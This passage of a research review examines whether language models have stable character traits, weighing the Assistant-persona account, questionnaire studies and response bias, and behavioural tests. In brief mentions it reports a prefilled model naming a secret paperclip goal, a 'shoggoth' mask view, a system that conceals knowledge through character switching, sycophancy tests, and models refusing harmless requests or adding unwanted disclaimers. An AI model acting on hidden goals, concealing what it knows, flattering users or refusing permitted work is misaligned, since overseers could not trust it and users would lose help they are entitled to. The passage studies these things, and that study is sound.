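They also point to behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have encouraged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. Because the phrase already implied a secret goal, the result is poor evidence that the model tends to have one, but better evidence that the paperclip goal came from those discussions.

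Most of the internal features that researchers can identify in a network carry over through post-training, which supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions associated with traits form early and still influence the finished model. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would exaggerate the overlap.

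Minder and colleagues added short first-person reflections by an ethical character to about a tenth of the pretraining documents for small models. Models that saw the reflections from the start later chose risky options in moral dilemmas less often than models that saw them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which had also trained on more text. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character. This is what one would expect if post-training attaches the Assistant to an existing character, though it could also mean that early training has more general lasting effects. A stronger test would be to predict a finished model's behaviour from its base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) sets out the prediction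 that the base model should explain a lot of the behaviour, or all of it on the strongest reading.

### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On one extreme view, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Researchers call this the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled monster in horror fiction. On the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, or it might play one character who is acting the part of another. It could also be following a story in which a helpful assistant will later become corrupt, though nothing in the assistant's present character suggests this.

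They illustrate the choosing mechanism with a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. The deployed system then conceals what the network could have answered, although neither character is dishonest. A deployed system can therefore have a trait that none of its characters has.

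Failures raise a similar difficulty. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, answered no, and then changed its answer. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was trying to play a coherent Assistant but did it badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because they can attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and everything else to poor acting. On their account, the companion's outburst could mean either that the Assistant is a self-critical character or that the network is failing to sustain a patient one.

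Shanahan agrees with the basic framework but told Pillay that it may be too human-centric, since models can also play "the fictional, the mythical, and the non-human". Marks and colleagues partly allow for this, citing work in which features related to Amazon's Alexa and to video game characters were active while a model was answering as the Assistant. If the Assistant is partly modelled on such things, its traits may not group as human traits do. Self-reproach in a person usually comes with worry and low mood, but a tester could not assume the same of the companion.

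### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, avoid most of these questions by defining traits through behaviour alone. A tester draws contexts c from a chosen distribution d, and the model produces a response r to each. A character trait measure is any function m that turns a set of these pairs into a score:

m(⟨(c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

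The trait is the particular score s, such as truthfulness of 90%. A character is a list of such scores. A model exhibits a trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation from s is small over repeated samples. If S is the score on one sample, that quantity is

E[(S − s)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − s)²

so it is small only when the scores vary little and their average is close to s.

In one experiment they gave three OpenAI models 100 samples of 100 yes-or-no questions designed to reveal hostility to gay and transgender people. GPT-4 gave the fewest hostile answers and varied the least. Ward and colleagues followed traits through a conversation. They call a trait stationary if it stays the same throughout, and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in the conversation. Truthfulness and harmfulness could each be stationary or reflective, depending on the context. The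 companion's self-reproach would be reflective if one harsh sentence about itself made the next more likely.

Under the definition, the trait belongs to a network on a given distribution of contexts. The two products' system prompts create different distributions, and the network has a low self-reproach score on one and a high score on the other. There is no further fact about which score is really the network's own. This is close to the modest view of human traits as descriptions that leave open what causes the behaviour.

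Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude internal states, so their definition cannot distinguish a calm network from a bad-tempered one whose outbursts a filter removes. It also omits some of what psychologists require of a personality trait. A score counts as a trait even if every model has the same one, and even if it would change on a slightly different set of questions. Consistency also depends on sample size. Ward and colleagues want to avoid crediting traits to a model that answers at random, but a model that tosses a fair coin for every answer will score close to 50% on any large sample. Its scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over 100 questions and half a point over 10,000. With enough questions, its scores are consistent enough to count as a trait under the definition, such as being 50% hostile.

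### Whether a character can have mental states

A trait such as despair seems to involve more than a pattern of words. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that simulated characters could plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if attributing them predicts its behaviour more efficiently and reliably than any lower-level description. They do not try to prove that view and take no position on whether characters are conscious.

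Keeling and Street start with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out invented characters. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a rambling bard. One can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen, but Roberta's own mind already explains what the queen does, including the moments when Roberta drops the part. The players' two minds are therefore enough to explain the game, without two more for the characters. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because no player with a coherent mind is acting out the character, which leaves the character's own mind as the simplest explanation of what it does.

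They also compare chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who tried to predict Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, since nothing the ball does could prove either of them wrong. Users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, by contrast, can check its reply. This is a good argument that the chatbot has real dispositions, but it supports the claim that the chatbot has mental states only for someone who accepts Dennett's view.

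Jonathan Birch calls the lasting companion an illusion. Ten replies in one conversation might come from ten data centres, and he holds that only the transcript connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so different machines can sustain it, just as successive men play the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. If the user helps to sustain the character, its traits, such as the companion's despair, may come partly from the user.

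Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that the parts of a conversation are connected by much more than a transcript. When Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, computes what follows the 101st token, it can draw on stored results from each of the 100 earlier positions through 8 channels in each of 80 layers, or 64,000 channels. Birch could answer that the network computes all those results from the transcript, so another machine with the same parameters could reproduce them from the text alone. They would then disagree about whether it matters how the information is carried forward, as long as it is available.

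Other philosophers treat role-play as a reason not to attribute mental states to the model. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, cite a GPT model that described its stage fright, complete with a racing heart and sweating palms. The model has no heart or palms, so it was not reporting its own experience. They distinguish playing a character from realising one, which means having the character's mental states. Chalmers suggests that the difference depends on persistence, so that a system realises a character if it never drops it and always does what the character would do. Berger and Dung point out that nobody knows how much persistence is enough. It is also difficult to test whether a system realises a character, because a perfect role-player would by definition behave the same way as a system that does. A belief found inside the network could also be its representation of what the character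 believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability possibly the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If a small change of wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. They consider two replies, that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might lie beneath the variation. On the second reply, the companion despairs and the coding tool stays calm because each is giving its user what the product calls for.

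Researchers can test for dispositions without first settling any of this. Unlike "feels despair", the description "writes self-reproach after repeated failures" can be true of a system that has no mental states.

### Whether a player of every part has a character of its own

An improviser who can play both the calm engineer and the despairing friend reveals little about herself in either part. By the same reasoning, a network that can play any character would seem to have no character of its own. The argument is convincing for a base model, which has no default character and takes one from whatever text it receives.

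This argument is less convincing after post-training, because character depends on how a system tends to behave, not on how many parts it can play. Someone who speaks five languages may still use one of them by habit. If a network reliably returns to one character when nobody asks for another, and resists some attempts to change it, then it has a disposition to be that character. Keeling and Street also allow that a model may have a default character, especially after fine-tuning.

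Marks and colleagues found a pull of this kind with an imaginary coin toss. They wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task for heads and another for tails, and ended it just before the result. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They ran 50 versions, pairing five tasks the model liked with five it disliked and swapping the sides of the coin. The model generally favoured the result that led to the task it liked, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

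The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking. This is hard to explain if the Assistant is only a role that the network plays when its turn comes. The preferences may have spread to other characters, or the network itself may have acquired them. Either way, post-training created a tendency that the base model lacked. The test contrasts harmless tasks with ones that developers train models to refuse, so milder traits may have a weaker effect.

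The Assistant is the default within conversations, but a model may not adopt it outside them. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as part of a computer file. The default can also fail within conversations, as when other models were told to repeat one word many times and eventually produced text resembling their training data. Marks and colleagues cite other experiments that locate this default along a direction in the network's activity, called the "Assistant axis".

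A default character does not automatically have personality traits, because a trait must also distinguish one individual from another. Suppose that after twenty failures the network in the example breaks down in 5% of conversations with no system prompt, 1% with the coding prompt and 40% with the companion prompt. A second network breaks down in 1%, 0.2% and 10% of conversations in the same conditions. The prompts make a large difference to both, but the first network is more prone to self-reproach in all three conditions, so it makes sense to attribute that difference to the network. If the second network's rate with the companion prompt were 60% instead, the order would reverse for that prompt only. A tester could still say which coding tool was calmer and which companion despaired more often, but not which network was more despairing in general.

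## What personality questionnaires show

A tester who wants to compare two language models without running thousands of conversations can give both a personality questionnaire. Each item is a short statement, such as "I worry about things", and the respondent rates how well it describes them, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for a trait is the average rating across its items. Much of the research on the character of language models relies on this kind of self-report, in which the evidence is what respondents say about themselves.

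### The case for the scores

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier items could not influence later answers. They counted the point on the scale to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

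To check whether a questionnaire works, psychologists need many respondents whose scores vary. The researchers combined 50 short self-descriptions with various instructions and answer scales to make 1,250 versions of the text around the questionnaire items, and treated each version as a simulated respondent. One self-description was of someone who liked mushroom ravioli and worked in an animal shelter, and another was of someone who blogged about saltwater aquariums and was allergic to peanuts.

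They then applied the usual standards for tests given to people. Scores on the items for one trait should rise and fall together, which makes the overall score reliable. Extraversion scores on one questionnaire should correlate with extraversion scores on the other, and much less with scores for the other four traits. Scores should also correlate with 11 tests of related characteristics at least as strongly as they do in people. Some models met these standards under some prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for those given instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

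The researchers could also set the models' scores. They used 104 adjectives to describe characters at nine levels of each trait, and the models' answers could match the intended profile. The assigned traits also showed in social media posts the models wrote in character.

This is good evidence that a language model can play a character whose answers are consistent with each other. However, each model produced all 1,250 of its respondents, so the statistics describe differences between characters, not between models. Answering as an anxious person on request shows that a model can give such answers, but not that it tends to.

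Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" throughout their work, a later version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, includes a warning against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) supports this warning. It found that when models played assigned characters, their answers to the Big Five Inventory were about as reliable as people's but barely predicted what the models did.

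### Order, wording and language

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) examined how much scores change when nothing relevant to personality does. The project, PERSIST, collected more than two million answers from 25 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical outlook).

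In the main experiment, each model answered the items in 250 different orders, with its earlier answers still in the context window. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the software always took the most likely token and changes in the answers came from the order of the items. Larger models answered more consistently, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3.

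That figure is less serious than it sounds, because a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. Averaging across items can also reduce the variation. If the answers to nine items varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.3/√9 = 0.1. But they may not, since one early answer can influence all the later ones, and Tosato and colleagues report that reordering alone could shift the measured traits considerably.

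They also tried changes that one might expect to steady the answers:

- Letting a model reason before it answered generally made its answers vary more. Many models also became more confident in each individual answer. The researchers' explanation is that a model gives different reasons on different runs and follows them to different conclusions. These tests used a temperature of 0.6 and included two Claude models.
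- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in view made the four largest models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less so.
- Rewriting items to suit language models made no clear difference. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", but answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the old.

In a further test with 100 rewordings of each item, paraphrasing increased the variation in the four largest models but had no significant effect in the others.

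Tosato and colleagues suggest that language models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because it consists almost entirely of questionnaire answers. A standard deviation within each model also does not show whether the models' ranking would change.

Changing the questionnaire's language reversed the ranking of two chatbots on openness. A study in *Royal Society Open Science*, which PCWPlus described in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* in October 2026, gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five questionnaire in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. ChatGPT-4o scored higher for openness than DeepSeek-V3 in English (4.74 to 4.38) but lower in Chinese (4.03 to 4.81).

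An imperfect translation could make an item easier to agree with in one language, but that would tend to shift both models' scores in the same direction. *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs* (Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues, 2025) found weaker shifts when GPT-4o answered a different questionnaire in several languages, and concluded that translation did not explain all of them. GPT-4o also produced distinct profiles for five English-speaking countries by drawing on national stereotypes. The language of a questionnaire may similarly act as a cue to the kind of person who would answer it.

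The chatbots' answers were fairly consistent within each language, so the language effect looks like an if-then pattern, which is compatible with a disposition. The effect does rule out statements such as "ChatGPT-4o is more open than DeepSeek-V3" that don't specify the language of the test.

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports a November 2026 study that gave seven models the same questions ten times each, in German. Each model's answers were much the same every time. The models' answers scored higher for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than those of the 70 people in the study. Repeating the test in German cannot show whether the same profile would appear in English.

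### Agreement whatever the item says

Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. An anxious person will usually agree with the first and disagree with the second. However, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models frequently agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is highly unusual in people.

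Such answers suggest response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) worked out how much of the difference between models comes from this bias. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, at temperature 0 and without an assigned personality.

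The analysis starts from an equation for a single answer:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The respondent's trait level is θᵢ, their response bias is bᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The average answer to the forward items, F, is then θ + b, and the average answer to the reverse items, R, is 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

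θ = m + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − m

Suppose a model's average answer is 4.2 on the forward items for extraversion and 4.0 on the reverse ones. Its trait level is 3 + ½(4.2 − 4.0) = 3.1, and its bias is ½(4.2 + 4.0) − 3 = 1.1. The model is almost neutral on extraversion but has a strong tendency to agree. A tester who used only the forward items would score it 4.2 and call it an extravert, while one who used only the reverse items would score it 6 − 4.0 = 2.0 and call it an introvert.

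The same reasoning shows what separates one respondent from another. In a group that differs mainly in the trait, people with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the correlation ρ between the two is negative. In a group that differs mainly in bias, it is positive. If the noise is negligible, both averages have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², where σ_θ² is the variance of the trait and σ_b² that of the bias. Their covariance is σ_b² − σ_θ², so

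ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which means that bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. Five small or mid-sized models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations among models stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues excluded those five.

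The bias share compares two sources of difference, so it can be high even if the models' traits differ. If their trait levels had a standard deviation of 0.2 and their biases one of 0.45, the bias share would be 84%, and bias would obscure the trait differences on a questionnaire without balanced items.

Most models had trait estimates near the midpoint, which may show only that their answers depended little on the items' content, not that the models are moderate in everything. A model that answers 5 to every item, for example, gets a trait level of exactly 3. Strong bias also limits how extreme an estimate can be. With a bias of 1.1, the trait level must lie between 2.1 and 3.9, because anything outside that range would require an average answer above 5.

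More capable models were less biased, though size alone made little difference. Among the open models, the correlation between the amount of bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was only −0.14 to −0.25, and was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased, with a typical bias equal to the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Only ten proprietary models were tested, all in April and May 2026, so these figures give little idea of how later models would answer.

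### High reliability without a trait

Researchers often defend a personality score by showing that its items correlate with one another. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, applies the Spearman-Brown formula to items instead of occasions, using the average correlation between items after researchers recode the reverse-keyed ones. A high alpha normally suggests that the items measure the same thing, but that could be response bias rather than a personality trait.

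If respondents differ only in how readily they agree, and each pair of items on a ten-item forward-keyed scale correlates at 0.61, alpha is (10 × 0.61)/(1 + 9 × 0.61) = 0.94, which would look excellent in a published paper. If five of the items are reverse-keyed instead, a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on five items and low on the other five after the researcher reverses the scores. Twenty pairs of items still correlate at 0.61, but the other 25 correlate at −0.61. The average correlation is then −0.07, so the scale no longer appears reliable.

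Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They combined the five Big Five scales with 24 measures of willingness to take risks. Some of these 29 instruments were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A lottery task is balanced if the riskier option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so that a model that always picks B does not appear risk-seeking. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlation fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated with apparent reliability at −0.95 for the models, compared with −0.41 for people.

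The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten set-ups, which varied whether the prompt included earlier items, how the software read the model's answer and which end of the scale came first. On the IPIP-NEO, the correlations between forward and reverse averages hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse items without negation. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that language models misread the negations that reverse items often contain.

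They also drew up two profiles of each model, one from forward items and one from reverse items. The two profiles differed noticeably even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. On an index of average bias, the proprietary models scored 0.23, the open models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. The human score understates individual bias because people's tendencies to agree or disagree cancel out in the average. The bias shares of 9 to 16% better reflect how individuals answer.

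Response bias could explain many of the high reliabilities in earlier studies of models, but probably not all of those that Serapio-García and colleagues found. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, and at least 24 of them are reverse-keyed, so bias alone cannot push alpha above about 0.6. Where their simulated respondents answered this questionnaire with high reliability, the answers must have depended partly on what the items said.

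The two studies may be compatible because a description of a character gives a model a basis for its answers. Without one, the model has no obvious basis for saying whether it enjoys parties, and a preference for certain numbers can determine its answer. If this is right, questionnaires are better at measuring a character that the prompt describes than at finding one that it does not.

### Small differences and merged traits

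Even a balanced questionnaire needs items that suit language models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed five Big Five inventories and found that the original items did not describe language models adequately, although adapted items could. They gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

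A sentence such as "this model is more extraverted than that one" can describe only 3% of the variation, though the other 97% is not necessarily noise. If most developers train their models towards the same kind of assistant, one would expect nearly identical scores. Friendliness could then be a stable disposition of models without being a personality trait, as walking on two feet is for people.

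Four of the five dimensions also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so a model's score on one of the four would account for about 85% (0.92²) of the variance in its score on another. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness are distinct, and a kind person can be disorganised. If those two traits were among the four, the questionnaire could barely distinguish them in models.

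A single tendency to give socially desirable answers might produce this. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions and found that post-training moved scores towards traits that people admire. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on every favourable trait and lower on every unfavourable one. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable when a prompt contained 20 items instead of one, and 20 items together are much easier to recognise as a personality test.

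This appears to conflict with Meyer and colleagues, whose models clustered near the midpoint and had biases in both directions. A bias towards flattering answers would instead raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism, and their equation would count that effect as part of the trait. The difference may come from their study's design. They asked one item at a time, and half of their models had at most 7.5 billion parameters, both of which made flattering answers less likely.

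*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it examined had memorised material from common questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory. It also tested whether they could choose answers to reach a target score. Memorisation does not prove that a model uses the material when it answers, but it is another reason to distrust a flattering profile, as it would be with a job applicant who had studied the scoring key.

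To reduce socially desirable answering, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) replaced separate ratings with pairs of equally flattering statements about different traits. The respondent has to favour one statement over the other and so cannot claim every virtue. In nine models, this reduced socially desirable answering while still recovering the traits of characters that the researchers had assigned. The format seems worth keeping, but this result does not show that it can detect anxiety, for example, in a model's default behaviour, which is harder than recovering it from a prompt that describes an anxious character.

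Another approach is to abandon the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used items written for language models and found five replicable dimensions that did not match the human ones. They included verbosity, guardedness and a broad "good assistant" dimension, which resembles the merged traits that Zierahn and colleagues found. But the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same characteristics.

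### Failed tests and possible dispositions

In March 2026, four months before their study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues compared the existing evidence with the six features that psychologists expect of a trait. They concluded that none was fully met. The evidence is clearly unfavourable for some features and limited for others.

Language models' questionnaire scores are inconsistent across situations, shifting with the prompt, any assigned character and the user's style. Most studies also find little difference between models, which share an agreeable, conscientious and calm profile. The Big Five summarise models poorly because items such as "I leave my belongings around" cannot apply to a program, and models often refuse to answer them.

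The evidence on stability over time is much less settled. Some studies got similar scores on repeated testing but did not report the coefficients needed to judge stability, and a closer study found that stability was limited. Results are also mixed on whether the scores reflect anything internal or predict behaviour. For these features, "not fully met" means that nobody has shown that models have them, not that models have been shown to lack them.

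This evidence counts against using human questionnaires to measure a model's personality, but it does not show that the model has no stable way of behaving. Meyer and colleagues warn against "prematurely concluding that LLMs lack dispositions altogether". The questionnaires might be unsuitable for models, since many items presuppose a body or a social life. Or models might have no humanlike dispositions beyond those that post-training produced, such as helpfulness, or flattery as a side effect. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

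Their data do contain one stable tendency, the response bias itself. Its direction and size stayed much the same within a model, especially within one questionnaire, but differed between models. That makes it a disposition, though a narrow one of the kind Ryle called single-track, because it appears when a model has to pick a number or a labelled option. The bias is a nuisance to anyone measuring extraversion, but it could matter a great deal to a company that uses a model to rate job applications from 1 to 5.

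Better measurements might look for such tendencies directly. Meyer and colleagues point to one project that collects models' judgements of more than 100,000 words. It sets aside the judgements that models share and any general lean towards one end of the scale, then treats what remains as each model's individual pattern. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking at how strictly a model follows instructions, how it writes and how much it adapts to the user. A language model could plausibly have these characteristics, and a tester can observe them without asking the model to describe itself.

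Self-description may be especially unhelpful for rare behaviour, such as that of the imagined assistant that breaks down after repeated coding failures. If asked in a new conversation whether it gets upset easily, the assistant could answer "strongly disagree", which would fairly describe 99 conversations in 100. The question does not recreate the twenty failures that trigger the outburst. A person can remember the last time they lost their temper, but the assistant normally has no record of its other conversations. It could report the tendency accurately only if training had left some information about it in the parameters, or if the model had received text describing the outbursts.

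## What models do, in designed tests and in recorded work

A tester who distrusts a model's answers about itself can observe its behaviour instead. Psychologists studying people either set everyone the same task in a laboratory, which makes comparison easy, or record ordinary life across many more situations, as Newcomb did at his summer camp. Researchers have tried both with language models. The laboratory tasks mainly show how poorly self-reports predict what models do, while the records give better evidence on whether models have stable ways of behaving.

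### Self-reports and laboratory tasks

Post-training makes models describe themselves more consistently. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to six base models and to the post-trained version of each. One covered the Big Five and the other self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Their answers also varied 40.0% less on the Big Five and 45.1% less on self-regulation.

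Han and colleagues tested whether these steadier self-reports predicted behaviour by giving 12 post-trained models four tasks adapted from experiments on people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1.

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Stereotyping.** The model pairs terms for two social groups, such as typically white and typically Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
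- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and rates its confidence twice. One score is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, and another is the gap between the two ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score reflects whether it switches to the user's side.

Research on people supplied an expected direction for most pairings of a trait with a task. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, about 24% of the pairings showed a statistically significant relation, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. Of those significant relations, 52% ran in the human direction, where chance would give 50%. The models' self-reports may therefore have some connection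 with their behaviour, but not the one that human personality would lead us to expect.

Some larger models did better. The direction matched the human one in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the last was clearly above chance.

These figures for single models are a weaker test than they appear. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they tested whether runs with higher trait scores also showed more of the behaviour, whereas research on people compares one person with another. If a model's extraversion and taste for risk were both perfectly stable, its scores on each would vary between runs only by chance, and the analysis would find no relation between them. Post-training had already removed much of the variation in the self-reports. An analysis that pooled the models avoided some of this problem and gave similarly patchy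 results, but it had only 12 models to compare.

Han and colleagues then told models to be agreeable and tested how well they could tell from a model's scores whether it had received this instruction. In the figures they highlight, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by about 52 (e^3.95). An equivalent increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (e^0.03), which is indistinguishable from no effect. Other wordings of the instruction affected sycophancy slightly more, with odds ratios of up to 1.4. Telling models to be self-disciplined similarly changed their self-reports but did not detectably change their risk-taking.

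They go too far in concluding that current training shapes what models output but leaves their dispositions unchanged. An agreeable person need not give up a moral judgement because a stranger disagrees, so the task may not measure what the instruction changed. Instructions about character can change choices, as Gilg and colleagues found when Gemma chose very different tasks as an evil character than as its default character.

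### Imagined circumstances

Self-reports also change when a prompt describes a situation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b. Under neutral conditions, five repetitions gave almost the same scores. The researchers then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job.

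Divorce had some of the largest effects. On scales with a maximum of 60, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14, while its conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12. Yu and colleagues report that models often react far more strongly than people do, but their summary figures don't consistently support this. In those figures, Claude's overall reaction to divorce is close to the human one despite these large changes.

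A language model cannot get divorced, so a prompt that says it has in effect asks it to answer as a divorced person would. That request, rather than a disposition of the model, explains the gloomy answers. The benchmark also measured only questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show whether a model told that it has lost its job would work less carefully.

With GPT-4o-mini running in the AutoGen software framework, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in several of the imagined places. With the same model in another framework, CAMEL, they generally fell by about 4 to 6. The difference must have come from the surrounding software, through its instructions or its handling of the conversation. Even on a questionnaire, some of what looks like a model's personality is a property of the deployed system.

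### A questionnaire about what models do

Self-reports might predict behaviour badly because the questions are about human traits. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and had 25 models from 17 developers answer each item 30 times. Their answers formed factors for verbosity, guardedness, the broad "good assistant" dimension, deference (withholding judgement and keeping to the request) and boldness (originality and strong opinions).

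He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the same five characteristics. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Unreliable ratings alone could produce a low correlation, but the average of 0.09 is far below the limit that their unreliability sets. A measure with a reliability of R should not correlate with anything else above about √R, because the rest of its variation is noise. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 for verbosity and deference to 0.62 for guardedness, so self-reports could have reached correlations of roughly 0.55 to 0.78.

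The models' self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. Raters judged this trait more reliably than any other, yet the models' own answers correlated with the ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

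The same data give some support to the view that models have dispositions. Three language models also rated all 2,500 replies, and they agreed with the human raters about how the tested models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The raters were evidently responding to real differences in the replies, at least on these 20 requests, and the tested models' descriptions of themselves did not reflect most of those differences.

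On the "good assistant" dimension, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only the model judges could therefore have concluded that the self-reports were accurate. However, the difference between the correlations was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

### Traits from records of work

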